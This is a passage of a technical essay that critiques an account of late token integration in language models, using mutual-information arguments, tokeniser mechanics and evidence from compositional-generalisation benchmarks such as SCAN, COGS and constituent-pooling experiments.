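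Two positions can share little information even after a model has integrated the parts. Suppose a model reads A at position 1 and B at position 2, then replaces the contents of position 2 with C. The vector at position 2 now depends on both bits, but it shares 0 bits with A at position 1. A researcher who measured only the sharing between the two positions would miss the integration.

The table can also be used to test the claim about how much information merging loses. Aljaafari and colleagues pool vectors by taking their sum, their mean, the largest value in each coordinate, or only the last vector. If A and B are the values merged, their sum determines C, because C is 1 when the sum is 1 and 0 when the sum is 0 or 2. The mean is half the sum, so it also determines C. If the larger value is 0, C is 0, but if it is 1, C is 1 in only two cases out of three. The remaining uncertainty is 0.75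 × 0.918 = 0.69 bits, so merging keeps 0.31 of the 1 bit. The last value is B alone, which gives no information about C. The loss therefore ranges from 0 to 1 bit depending on the pooling method, although A and B share 0 bits in every case.

High shared information doesn't guarantee that merging loses little information either. Suppose two positions store the same bit with opposite signs, so that one holds +1 whenever the other holds −1. Each value determines the other, so they share 1 bit. But their sum and mean are always 0 and their maximum is always 1, so all three erase the bit, and only keeping the last vector preserves it.

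Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Through Generation*, give the general limit. If Z is a model's final representation and g is any fixed pooling rule, then

I(Y; Z) ≥ I(Y; g(Z)),

because the pooled vector depends on the target Y only through Z. They conclude that pooling inevitably discards information. The theorem itself is milder, since it allows the two sides to be equal, as they are for the sum in the table. How much a model loses depends on the pooling rule and on how its vectors encode things. Accuracy may also fall when no information is lost, because the later layers learned to read separate vectors and may not be able to use a merged one.

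### What byte-pair encoding optimises

The published version relies on the claim that common tokenisation methods explicitly minimise redundancy between adjacent tokens. Aljaafari and colleagues cite no study for this claim, and it describes the best-known method inaccurately.

Byte-pair encoding, which produced the tokenisers of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen, starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, roughly one per letter. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers have chosen. It selects pairs by frequency and doesn't use mutual information.

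A pair of symbols can be frequent even when the first provides no information about the second. For example, a text with a million neighbouring pairs of symbols might contain "e" 100,000 times, "t" 90,000 times and the pair "et" 9,000 times. Chance alone would produce 100,000 × 90,000 / 1,000,000 = 9,000 such pairs, so an "e" provides no information about whether a "t" follows. If "q" occurs 1,000 times and is always followed by "u", which occurs 30,000 times, chance would produce only 30 "qu" pairs. The text has 1,000, so seeing "q" makes "u" 33 times as likely. Byte-pair encoding would still merge "et" before "qu", because it merges the more frequent pair first.

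WordPiece, which Aljaafari and colleagues also mention, comes closer to their description. In its usual form it divides the count of a pair by the counts of its two parts, so it would merge "qu" first. Byte-pair encoding also removes some redundancy in practice, since many pairs are frequent because their parts belong together. Once "qu" is a single token, the dependence between its letters is no longer between tokens.

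That does not settle how much information the remaining tokens share. Byte-pair encoding leaves rare words in pieces, and those pieces can predict one another almost perfectly. After the first few letters of "Szczecin", the rest is nearly certain. Pooling experiments merge exactly these words, so it is odd to expect low redundancy between their tokens. Aljaafari and colleagues themselves begin with the intuition that such pieces, in their example "m", "amm" and "al", share a lot of information.

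Both versions also describe reducing redundancy as a way to shrink the vocabulary, but every merge adds an entry. GPT-2's vocabulary consists of 256 single-byte tokens, 50,000 tokens made by merges, and one end-of-document marker. It is smaller than a list of all English words and names because the merging stops early.

Developers build the tokeniser before pretraining begins, so any redundancy it removes is gone before the next-token loss has any effect. If tokenisers caused late integration, changing the training target would not fix it, and the remedy would be to split text differently.

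### Systematic languages keep information between units low

Research on human language gives a reason to doubt that low sharing is a bad sign at all. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, asked why languages build sentences from separate words with their own meanings. They measured the predictive information of a language, which is the mutual information between the past of a stream of symbols and its future. It is roughly how much a listener has to remember in order to predict what comes next as well as possible. In their calculation, h_n is the average uncertainty about a symbol given the n − 1 symbols before it, and h is the level that this uncertainty approaches as n grows. Then

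predictive information = (h_1 − h) + (h_2 − h) + (h_3 − h) + ...

The sum is small when a short stretch of recent text is enough to predict well.

In one simulation, the meanings were the outcomes of three independent weighted coins, and a language assigned each of the eight outcomes its own string of three letters, "a" or "b". In a systematic language, each letter gives the result of one coin, while in a holistic language the strings have no regular relation to the coins. The example systematic language had 2 bits of predictive information and the example holistic language had 2.17. The 2 bits are only the information needed to track the position in a repeating cycle of three letters and a separator, since log₂ 4 = 2. Of the 40,320 ways to pair the eight meanings with the eight strings, only the systematic languages reached the minimum predictive information.

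Futrell and Hahn then made the outcomes of two of the coins correlated. The fully systematic language was still the best while the correlation was weak, but once it was strong enough, the best language expressed the two correlated coins as a single unit and the third coin separately. They see the same pattern in real words. The features of a cat, such as being furry and being a mammal, go together, and "cat" expresses them all at once. Number is fairly independent of those features, and English gives it a separate ending, "-s". In English text, the meaning features of a verb were more strongly related to one another than to those of its object.

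Evidence from other languages supports the same conclusion. In all 61 languages whose vocabularies were tested, the real words had lower predictive information than versions with their sounds scrambled. Among the possible orders of article, numeral, adjective and noun, those with lower predictive information tended to be more common across the world's languages (correlation −0.69). The result was weakest for Latin noun endings, which each combine several grammatical features and are the least systematic of the five sets examined.

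So codes whose units share little information turn out word-like and systematic, which is nearly the reverse of the suggestion that low sharing prevents composition. The comparison is limited because Futrell and Hahn studied languages and trained no language models, and their quantity relates everything before a point to everything after it, whereas the disputed one relates two vectors in a network. Their account also implies that the pieces of a single word should share a lot of information, which agrees with Aljaafari and colleagues' intuition about "mammal", but it gives no reason to expect the same of the words in a phrase.

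Futrell and Hahn think language models succeed because natural language limits how much information a predictor must extract from earlier text. If so, the systematic structure of language makes next-token prediction easier, and a model that exploits this structure has an advantage in training.

### Pairs of tokens and blocks of text

Measuring the information shared by pairs of tokens can also miss most of the information shared by larger parts of a text. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two-point mutual information, between two tokens a given distance apart, from bipartite mutual information, between two neighbouring blocks of text. In the exclusive-or example, every two-point value is 0, but the block AB shares 1 bit with C.

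Two-point values can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting more long-range structure than a text has. Chen and colleagues describe a text that repeats a single randomly chosen token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, any two tokens in it would share 15.6 bits however far apart they are, far more than tokens in real text do. Two blocks of any length would also share only 15.6 bits, because one token determines all the others. Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of distributions whose two-point values fall with distance in the same way, while their bipartite information grows at very different rates.

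In books published before 1919 and Wikipedia articles, Chen and colleagues found that the information shared by two tokens fell steadily as the distance between them increased, while the information shared by two neighbouring blocks kept growing with the blocks' length, over thousands of tokens. They estimated the information shared by blocks, called bipartite information, with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. They subtracted the model's loss on the second block after reading the first from its loss on the second block alone, and corrected for blocks that begin mid-sentence.

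Both terms in that subtraction are next-token losses summed over a block. A model lowers its loss on the second block by using any information the first block shares with it, including information that no single pair of tokens reveals. The objective therefore rewards a model for capturing bipartite information, even when individual pairs of tokens share very little.

### Measuring information inside a network

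Aljaafari and colleagues report no estimate of the mutual information between token representations in the published text or appendices. They proposed the account to explain the pooling results, so those results are not independent evidence for it.

There appears to be no published measurement of how much information linked tokens share across layers or over the course of training. The closest example is from Kowsher and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to classify film reviews and estimated the mutual information between pairs of tokens. The predicted label "positive" had mutual information of 0.47 with "funny" and 0.34 with "pretty". These figures relate a label to words in the review, in one finished model, so they don't show whether training raises or lowers the information shared between the parts of a phrase.

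The lack of measurements is understandable, because the quantity is hard to define usefully. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain the problem for ordinary networks without attention in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Such a network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same internal values. If different inputs always give at least slightly different values, the values identify the input exactly. The mutual information between the inputs and a layer then equals the entropy of the inputs if there are finitely many, whatever the weights, and is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, therefore calls the quantity vacuous for almost all settings of such a network's weights.

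Transformers have the same property. Nikolaou and colleagues, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), proved that different prompts lead to different hidden-state vectors under certain conditions. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all these conditions.

This poses a problem for the claim that training makes linked tokens share less information. The vector at "al" identifies the whole text through "al". That text determines the earlier vector at "m", because each position's vector depends only on the text up to that position. The vector at "al" therefore contains all the information in the vector at "m", and the mutual information between them is as high as it can be. The proof applies to nearly all weights, so training would not lower this value. A transformer cut off after an early layer is a smaller transformer, so the same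 should hold inside the network from the first attention step onward.

The first step of the argument changes too. If the last layer L already identifies the text, the uncertainty H(Y | R_L(X)) equals the entropy of the next token given that text. Training can't lower this entropy, only the divergence. The last layer contains the text's information about the next token from the start, and the model learns to turn it into a prediction.

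People who worry about integration don't mean exact mutual information, since much of it may lie in tiny differences between vectors that no later layer can use. The claim would be better if it concerned information that later layers can readily use. But Aljaafari and colleagues' derivation is about the exact quantity, and an argument about usable information would need different premises. For example, usable information can grow from layer to layer, so the data-processing inequality does not apply to it.

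An earlier finding that training lowers the information in a network was an artefact of how the information was estimated. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that a layer's information about its input falls over a long stretch of training, which they called compression. They estimated the information by binning, which means rounding each internal value to a coarse grid and counting. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with finer grids on the same network, which had 4,096 equally likely inputs. As the bins shrank, the estimates throughout training approached the true value, which was constant at ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats. The binned estimate did reflect a real change, as inputs of the same class came to have similar internal values.

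Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by adding a small amount of random noise to every internal value, so that differences smaller than the noise no longer count. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the average number of errors was 50 without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1 and 86 at 0.2. With noise, the information about the input did fall during training in some cases, and its changes always followed the clustering.

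Estimating it still takes many samples. Goldfeld and colleagues show that any good estimate of the entropies involved needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of values in the layer. Their guaranteed error is proportional to c^d/√n, where d is the number of values, n is the number of samples and c is a constant. Even if c were only 1.1, one GPT-2 vector of 768 values would need about 10⁶⁴ samples for an error of one nat. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer samples can be enough in practice. In one of their experiments, the guarantee required 4 billion samples, but 4 million were enough.

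Shared information is hard to estimate even between plain tokens, where no network is needed. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion possible pairs, so most pairs are rare or absent in any sample, and a simple count exaggerates how much information distant tokens share. Chen and colleagues had to correct for this. They also cite an earlier study whose estimates had 50 tokens sharing more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible, since the 150 include the 50.

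A fair test of the claim would fix a noise level that leaves a model's predictions intact. It would then estimate, layer by layer, how much information the vectors of tokens in the same word or phrase share, using copies of the model saved from the start of training to the end. If Aljaafari and colleagues are right, this shared information should fall as the loss falls. It would still be necessary to show that the fall is linked to performance on new combinations. Goldfeld and colleagues found evidence in their own networks that a fall in a layer's information may not be causally related to the ability to handle new inputs.

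## Testing a model on combinations it has not seen

Testing a model on held-out combinations gives the most direct evidence of whether it can compose, provided that surface correlations don't help it pass. To build such a test, researchers choose the parts and decide which combinations to hold out. They run a baseline that uses only co-occurrence to see how well it scores, and they check that no test item was in the training data. A mistake at any of these steps can raise or lower the scores for reasons unrelated to composition.

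### How each step can go wrong

SCAN, a well-known test of this kind, shows how much results depend on the choice of parts. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, wrote a small grammar that produces 20,910 commands, which a network has to translate into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. In one experiment, the training data had "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command but "jump" only by itself. Lake and Baroni then tested 180 designs of recurrent network on commands such as "jump twice", and the best one got 1.2% right.

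When Lake and Baroni treated "turn left" the same way, the best network scored 90.3%. Left turns also occur in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen that action in longer sequences. Jumps occurred only in the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni accepted that the network might have lacked evidence that jumping was the same sort of action as walking, so they added some composed "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A score near zero may therefore mean only that a model has seen too little of one part. But a network that had learned the rule for "twice" would not need dozens of examples of jumping.

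Holding out combinations at random usually makes a test too easy. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one scored 99.8% on the rest. One test command was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". Each half had appeared 83 times in training as part of other commands, so the network only had to join two large familiar pieces. Even when trained on 4% of the commands, it scored about 93%.

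A test that uses longer sequences than the training data can be hard for reasons other than composition. In another SCAN experiment, networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions were tested on sequences of 24 or more, and the best scored 20.8%. When the researchers forced that network to produce the right number of actions, it scored 60.2%, so much of its failure came from stopping at the wrong point.

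A baseline shows how high a model could score without composition. Suppose a test asks where people's mothers were born, and 60% of the people with any given surname have mothers from the same town. A program that only counts which towns go with which surnames scores 60%, so a model's score of 65% is very little evidence of composition. If the researchers choose people whose surnames don't help predict the town, and ten towns are equally common, the same program scores 10%, and a model's score of 65% is strong evidence of composition.

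Memorisation can look like partial success when the test set includes training items. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers to apply five functions in a row to a string of six symbols. Each of the five steps had five options, including doing nothing, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Models that had to give the result immediately scored 66% after training on 2,000 of the combinations, but this average appears to cover all 3,125, including those 2,000. There were ten symbols, so a guess is right one time in ten. A model that memorised the 2,000 and guessed on the other 1,125 would therefore score (2,000 + 112.5) / 3,125 = 68%. With 1,000 and 500 combinations in training, the same calculation gives 39% and 24%, and the models scored 38% and 21%, so memorisation is enough to explain all three results.

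Researchers who train a model in an invented world know exactly what the training data contain, so they can check that a test combination is absent. Such a check is rarely practical with ordinary text. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, give this as the reason studies of systematicity typically use synthetic languages.

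### SCAN, COGS and "Faith and Fate"

Later work on SCAN showed that scores depend heavily on how the data is split between training and testing. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduces new ways of recombining familiar words and reports considerable generalisation in recurrent networks.

Wold and colleagues found more generally that a transformer's success on new combinations depended on how varied its training data were. They used a modified SCAN that has eight verbs and always joins two clauses. One verb never appeared in the first clause in training but always did in the test. They varied how evenly the eight verbs were spread over the second clause, measured by entropy, which is 0 bits if the verb is always the same and 3 bits if all eight are equally common. An ordinary transformer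 with under 5 million weights did poorly at 1 bit and almost perfectly at 3 bits. Doubling the number of distinct training examples from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference, as did using a larger model. A network with a built-in symmetry between verbs solved the task at every entropy level, so the task was always solvable.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a test closer to English. A network reads a sentence and writes its meaning in a logical notation that records who did what to whom. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 21 kinds of mismatch with the training data, with 1,000 sentences each. The networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds. On the mismatched sentences, a transformer averaged 35% and two recurrent networks averaged 32% and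 16%. These averages had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across random seeds, so one run is weak evidence.

The networks did best when they had to put a familiar word into a familiar sentence structure, and almost always failed when the structure was new. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" described only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The networks got almost every sentence like "The cake on the table burned" wrong. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help. Giving 100 training examples for each held-out word instead of one helped, but only on the tests of familiar words in familiar structures.

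*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that the single-word cases amount to learning to fill fixed templates, so only the new structures really test compositional generalisation. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the logical notation strongly affect scores. Some wrong answers may therefore come from the awkward output format rather than from misunderstanding the sentence. Kim and Linzen trained their networks only on COGS, without pretraining, so the scores are weak evidence about what a model learns by predicting ordinary text.

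*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) studied tasks with many steps, including multiplication of long numbers. According to *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero et al., 2024), Dziri and colleagues found that language models do not generalise well to calculations that are deeper or wider than the ones they know. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) reports that they also observed that transformers solve such tasks by matching pieces of the calculation to pieces seen before.

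Thomm and colleagues retested two of the tasks and added two of their own, measuring how much data a model needs to learn a composition. In one new task, the model follows a route between words, matching the last two letters of each word to the first two letters of the next, and lists the right-hand neighbour of every word on the route. A 150-million-parameter Llama-style model trained from scratch learned all the sub-tasks, such as following the route and copying neighbours. But it needed a million examples to learn the whole task, about ten times as many as it needed for all the sub-tasks together, and training on the sub-tasks barely helped.

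The sub-tasks contained what was needed to learn the whole task. A simple search procedure with 121 adjustable settings learned the whole task from one example when given the sub-tasks as ready-made operations. A transformer with only 28 million weights learned it from 300,000 examples when an additional loss trained its middle layers on the intermediate steps, while the larger model scored 0% with the same amount of data. The difficulty therefore came at least partly from the training signal.

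Not all of this evidence counts against next-token loss, though. Thomm and colleagues computed the loss on every token, including those in the question, as in ordinary pretraining, and report that computing it only on the answer gave worse results. They also found that GPT-4 and Gemini failed on all four tasks when given a description and worked examples, but those models were from 2024 or earlier.

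### How much data a pattern matcher needs

Chang and colleagues calculated how much a learner can infer by swapping fragments that behave alike. Suppose a's mother and d's aunt are the same person, and the training text includes "a's mother's birthplace is c" and "d's aunt's birthplace is c". The two phrases then give the same result in the same context. If the text also includes "d's aunt's employer is e", a learner can substitute one phrase for the other and infer that a's mother's employer is e, without representing the person both phrases refer to.

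In their formal version, an input has three tokens x₁, x₂ and x₃, for example a person, a relation and an attribute. The answer is

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where f₁ gives the bridge, here the mother, and f₂ gives the answer. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if the training data show them in at least k shared contexts and they give the same answer in every context they share. Now connect any two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of a training set consists of every input that a chain of these connections links to a training example. Outside the coverage, a learner that relies only on substitution has nothing to go on.

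To test the idea, Chang and colleagues filled in f₁ and f₂ at random, so that no other regularity could help, and trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch. They used 70% of each function's entries and held out many combinations of those entries. With 50 tokens, accuracy on questions involving an unseen entry stayed at about 2%, the level of guessing, however long training went on. For held-out combinations of seen entries, 5,000 examples were enough to put every test question inside the coverage for k = 1, but this was not enough for accurate answers. Questions backed by more shared contexts improved sooner, and accuracy jumped to nearly perfect only at around 20,000 examples, about a third of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations.

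The amount of training data must grow at least quadratically with the number of tokens, n. There are n² possible pairs (x₁, x₂), and each example contains only one. Since f₁ is random, a learner cannot infer its value for one pair from other pairs, so every pair has to appear in training.

If the learner needs k shared contexts, the requirement is higher, as a rough count shows. About n pairs lead to the same bridge. If the training set contains a share p of all n³ inputs, two such pairs both appear with a given third token with probability p², so they have about np² contexts in common. While np² is small, the chance of at least k shared contexts is roughly (np²)ᵏ. Each pair has about n possible partners, so it can expect to have one with enough evidence when

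n(np²)ᵏ ≈ 1.

Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives a training set of about n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) examples. The exponent is 2 when k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. In the revised version of the work, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) prove that, up to logarithmic factors, this many examples are sufficient for some two-hop tasks, and also necessary when k is at least 2.

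They then measured how much data the models actually needed, using sets of roughly 50 to 200 tokens. The last column of the table shows how much more data each exponent implies when the number of tokens doubles.

| Task | Measured exponent | Data needed for twice the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops, answer only | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| Three hops, answer only | 2.58 | 6.0 times |
| Two hops, steps written out | 2.09 | 4.3 times |
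| Three hops, steps written out | 1.76 | 3.4 times |
| Five hops, steps written out | 1.80 | 3.5 times |

Larger models did not need less data. The exponent for two hops was 2.13 with 68 million weights, 2.26 with 96 million and 2.28 with 1.5 billion. Mamba, an architecture without attention, had an exponent of 2.00. In these tasks, the data requirement appears to come from the data themselves.

Writing out the steps helped because it turned a long chain into a series of single lookups, and the exponents for two, three and five hops became much closer to one another. But an exponent below 2, fitted over such a small range, does not reliably predict results for much larger vocabularies.

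Written steps helped less when one input affected the answer in two ways. In the question "How much older than a is a's mother?", a determines both who the mother is and the age to compare hers with. Even if a's mother and d's aunt are the same person, the two phrases may not give the same answer, because a and d may differ in age. A learner can therefore swap two phrases only if they start from the same person. On a task with this structure, the models failed to reach full accuracy on held-out combinations even when training contained 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possibilities. Written steps improved accuracy, but it stayed below 100% under conditions that gave perfect accuracy on the ordinary two-hop task.

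The coverage result applies to any learner that relies only on substitution, whatever its loss, so it cannot show that next-token prediction is at fault. Chang and colleagues also removed much of what could help a model with real language. Their models saw only the combined questions, whereas ordinary text often states the separate facts, such as that b is a's mother and that b was born in c. A real fact can also serve as either hop of a question, so a model can reuse what it learns about it, but in these experiments f₁ and f₂ were unrelated. The result is still relevant to rare facts, because a combination that appears in few contexts gives a pattern matcher little evidence, even in a huge body of text.

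### When networks do generalise

Ramesh and colleagues found strong compositional generalisation in transformers trained with the ordinary next-token loss. When the training text included the result after each of the five functions, training on 50 combinations was enough for 98% accuracy on all 3,125, and 100 were enough for about 100%. A model trained only on single functions scored 14%, slightly above guessing, and adding 10 combinations to its training data raised this to 93%. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the next-token loss itself rules out composition.

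Architecture and training data both mattered. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, failed in the same setting. Transformers trained with each function in a fixed place in the sequence mastered every combination in that order, but their accuracy was close to chance when a function moved to another place.

Models did much worse when they had to answer immediately, scoring 66%, which memorisation can explain. One pass through the network has to compute all five functions, each in a later layer than the one before, so the network may need copies of the same function at several depths. Ramesh and colleagues proved that a transformer able to do this exists, but their trained models didn't learn to do it, which fits the claim that training limits compositional generalisation. The exception was when one function changed the symbols and the other only changed their order. In that case, training on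 250 of 625 combinations gave 99% accuracy with immediate answers. The researchers suggest this worked because the two functions act on separate features of the input.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that, in some settings and given enough data, larger networks generalise better to unseen combinations, even though they also have more room to memorise. They mostly studied plain feed-forward networks, which are also a component of transformers. Each task was built by adding together the weights of a few modules from a larger set. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules per task, but the number needed in training grew more slowly. With 16 modules, combined up to three at a time, the networks' predictions explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out combinations. They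 also proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules.

This seems to contradict the finding that 20 times more weights made no difference, but the tasks were very different. A network has to learn a random table entry by entry, because knowing one entry doesn't help it predict another. Adding modules together is one simple operation, so a network that learns it can apply it to any of the modules. Language probably contains both kinds of material, since grammar is more like the shared operation and facts about particular people are more like the table.

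Redhardt and colleagues also found that the training tasks must include every module, and that no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the rest. In studies of images, too, the variety of data matters more than the amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained vision models on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. Accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the unseen combinations. More images of the same combinations did not fix this, but a greater variety of concepts and combinations helped.

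### Where current models stand

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write that language models can solve superhuman tasks but are unreliable at solving new problems by composing familiar ones. They studied harnesses, the software that controls what text a model reads at each step and which tools it can use. In their preferred harness, a long document stays outside the model's input, and the model writes short programs that send pieces of the document to new calls to a language model and combine the answers.

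The researchers trained a model inside this harness on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Its results on the long tasks closely followed its results in training, while the same model without a harness carried over less of what it had learned. They think this is because each call receives a short, familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new. The program therefore does much of the composition, so these results are weaker evidence about what happens inside the network.

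On eight difficult benchmarks, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in 2026, averaged 30.5 points alone and 46.1 in the harness. RLM-27B, a version trained further on synthetic examples, averaged 58.5. Zhang and colleagues then chose 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and gave it four in a row, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. If its success on each task were independent, it would solve all four about 90% of the time (0.975⁴), but it did so only 55.2% of the time. Part of the gap may come from choosing tasks the model had already solved, which makes 97.5% an overestimate of its success rate. Much of the difficulty was still in combining the tasks, because training the model to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself raised the figure from 55.2% to 77.5%.

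The strongest commercial models appear to have no published 2026 scores on a test with known training data and properly held-out combinations. Outsiders seldom know what text these models learned from, so they can't check whether a test item is new to the model.

Even a perfect score on such a test would not isolate the effect of pretraining. These models write out intermediate steps, which greatly improved generalisation in experiments by Ramesh and colleagues. Developers also train these models further with reinforcement learning, which can reward a whole correct output instead of each correct token, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026). In 2026 AI produced computer-checked proofs of open conjectures, but these are evidence about whole systems that combine models, written steps, further training and proof-checking software.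 Failures are just as hard to trace to one cause. When RLM-27B fails on a chain of four tasks, the reason could be its pretraining, its later training or how the harness presents the tasks.

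## Looking for composed meaning inside a model

Researchers examine token representations to find out whether a model combined "law" and "school" into a representation of that kind of institution or only stored facts that tend to follow the two words. A right answer about a law school could come from either.

Researchers can read the vectors a model computes for a phrase, either by comparing them with one another or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a vector. A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about the property, but the model may never use that information. Researchers can also change the vectors and watch the output. If the output changes as they predicted, the model uses what they changed. If it only gets worse, they may have destroyed the phrase's meaning, or they may have given later layers a kind of vector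 that never came up in training.

### Early tests with word order

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, tested whether five models had similar vectors for similar phrases, using 3,345 pairs of short phrases that people had rated for similarity. At first the vectors matched the ratings closely. But similar phrases often share words, so the vectors could match the ratings just by encoding which words each phrase contains.

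To remove this cue, Yu and Ettinger kept only the 410 pairs that use the same two words in opposite order. People rated the similarity of "law school" and "school law" at 0.38 out of 1, and that of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81. On these pairs, the correlation between the models' vectors and people's ratings often fell to about zero, and it stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in full sentences. In another test, a classifier had to tell paraphrases from other phrases. When every pair shared exactly half its words, the classifier's best accuracy was around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

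Aljaafari and colleagues cite this result as evidence that language models represent phrases poorly. But it is weak evidence about next-token prediction, because four of the five models learned by filling in hidden words and the fifth, XLNet, learned by predicting words in shuffled order.

### Merging a phrase into one vector

In constituent pooling, Aljaafari and colleagues run a model on a prompt up to a chosen layer, then replace the vectors for each group of tokens with their sum, mean or maximum, or with the last vector in the group. At the word level, a group is all the tokens of one word. At the phrase level, a parser (a program that analyses sentence structure) supplies the groups. A 15-token prompt whose only multi-token word has three tokens shrinks to 13 positions. The remaining layers process the shorter sequence, and the researchers check whether the answer is still right.

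The three tasks come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The model has to name a word from its definition, give a synonym, or give a more general term, such as "animal" for "cat". Aljaafari and colleagues tested eight models with between 124 million and 8 billion weights. They counted only the examples that the unmodified model answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and losses are in percentage points. This left few examples in some cases. Llama3-8B was right on 25% of the definitions, and GPT-2 small on only 2.6% of the synonyms, about 200 words.

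The table gives the points lost on the definition task after word-level pooling at different depths in the network.

| Model and pooling method | 1% of depth | 25% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, mean | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama3-8B, last token | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2B, mean | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-2B, maximum | 97.9 | 86.3 | 52.4 | 6.9 |

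The results depend heavily on the pooling method. At 1% of depth, with the same tokens and layer, Llama3-8B loses a quarter of its correct answers with one method and practically all of them with another, which keeps only the last vector. Word-level pooling shortens the model's definition prompts by only about 10% on average. If it only removed the meaning of a word or two, the model should still get some answers right from the rest of the definition. The 100-point loss suggests that keeping only the last vector breaks something the model needs for every prompt.

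Losses were much larger on the short prompts of the other tasks. With mean pooling on the synonym task, Llama3-8B lost 99.9 points at 1% of depth, 83.5 at 25% and 50.6 at 75%. These prompts contain little except the word itself, so the model has almost no other context to use.

Phrase-level pooling did even more damage. With mean pooling, GPT-2 large lost 90 points on definitions at 1% of the model's depth and 42 points at 75%. Aljaafari and colleagues left out the phrase-level figures for the Gemma and Llama models because the outputs were unusable.

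They interpret the pattern as a sign that models put off combining tokens until later layers, and attribute this to the training objective. But the losses from merging tokens would shrink with depth even if a model never combined anything. The model reads its answer from the final position, so near the end of the network the other positions have little left to contribute, and merging them can do little harm. The phrase-level results at the last layer fit this explanation. Qwen-3B lost 62 points there with mean pooling, which can blend the final position with its neighbours, but only 2 points with last-token pooling, which leaves the final vector unchanged.

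The fall from 25.0 to 5.9 points in Llama3-8B is also hard to reconcile with late integration. Most of the improvement had happened by 25% of depth, around layer 8 of 32, as one would expect if the model assembles words in its first few layers.

### What the controls rule out

Merged vectors may be unlike anything the later layers received during training. Aljaafari and colleagues tried to rule this out with three variants of word-level pooling. The first merged random groups of tokens instead of words. The second, called broadcasting, copied the merged vector into every position of its group, so that the sequence kept its length. The third rescaled each merged vector to the same length as the originals, since averaging vectors usually shortens them. For models fine-tuned on the definition task, the table shows the accuracy that remained, averaged over the four pooling methods.

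| Model and depth | Words | Random groups | Broadcast | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 25% | 67.4 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2B, 75% | 80.5 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama3-3B, 25% | 68.9 | 39.0 | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| Llama3-3B, 75% | 85.1 | 77.1 | 5.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-2 large, 25% | 92.3 | 37.0 | 9.7 | 95.0 |
| GPT-2 large, 75% | 96.7 | 77.9 | 6.2 | 96.6 |

Rescaling made little difference except in Gemma-2B at 25% of depth, so vector length is probably not the main problem.

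Pooling random groups of tokens did between 8 and 55 points worse than pooling the tokens of a single word. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that pooling measures sensitivity to linguistic structure. If so, the result counts in the models' favour, because it means they treat words as units to some extent.

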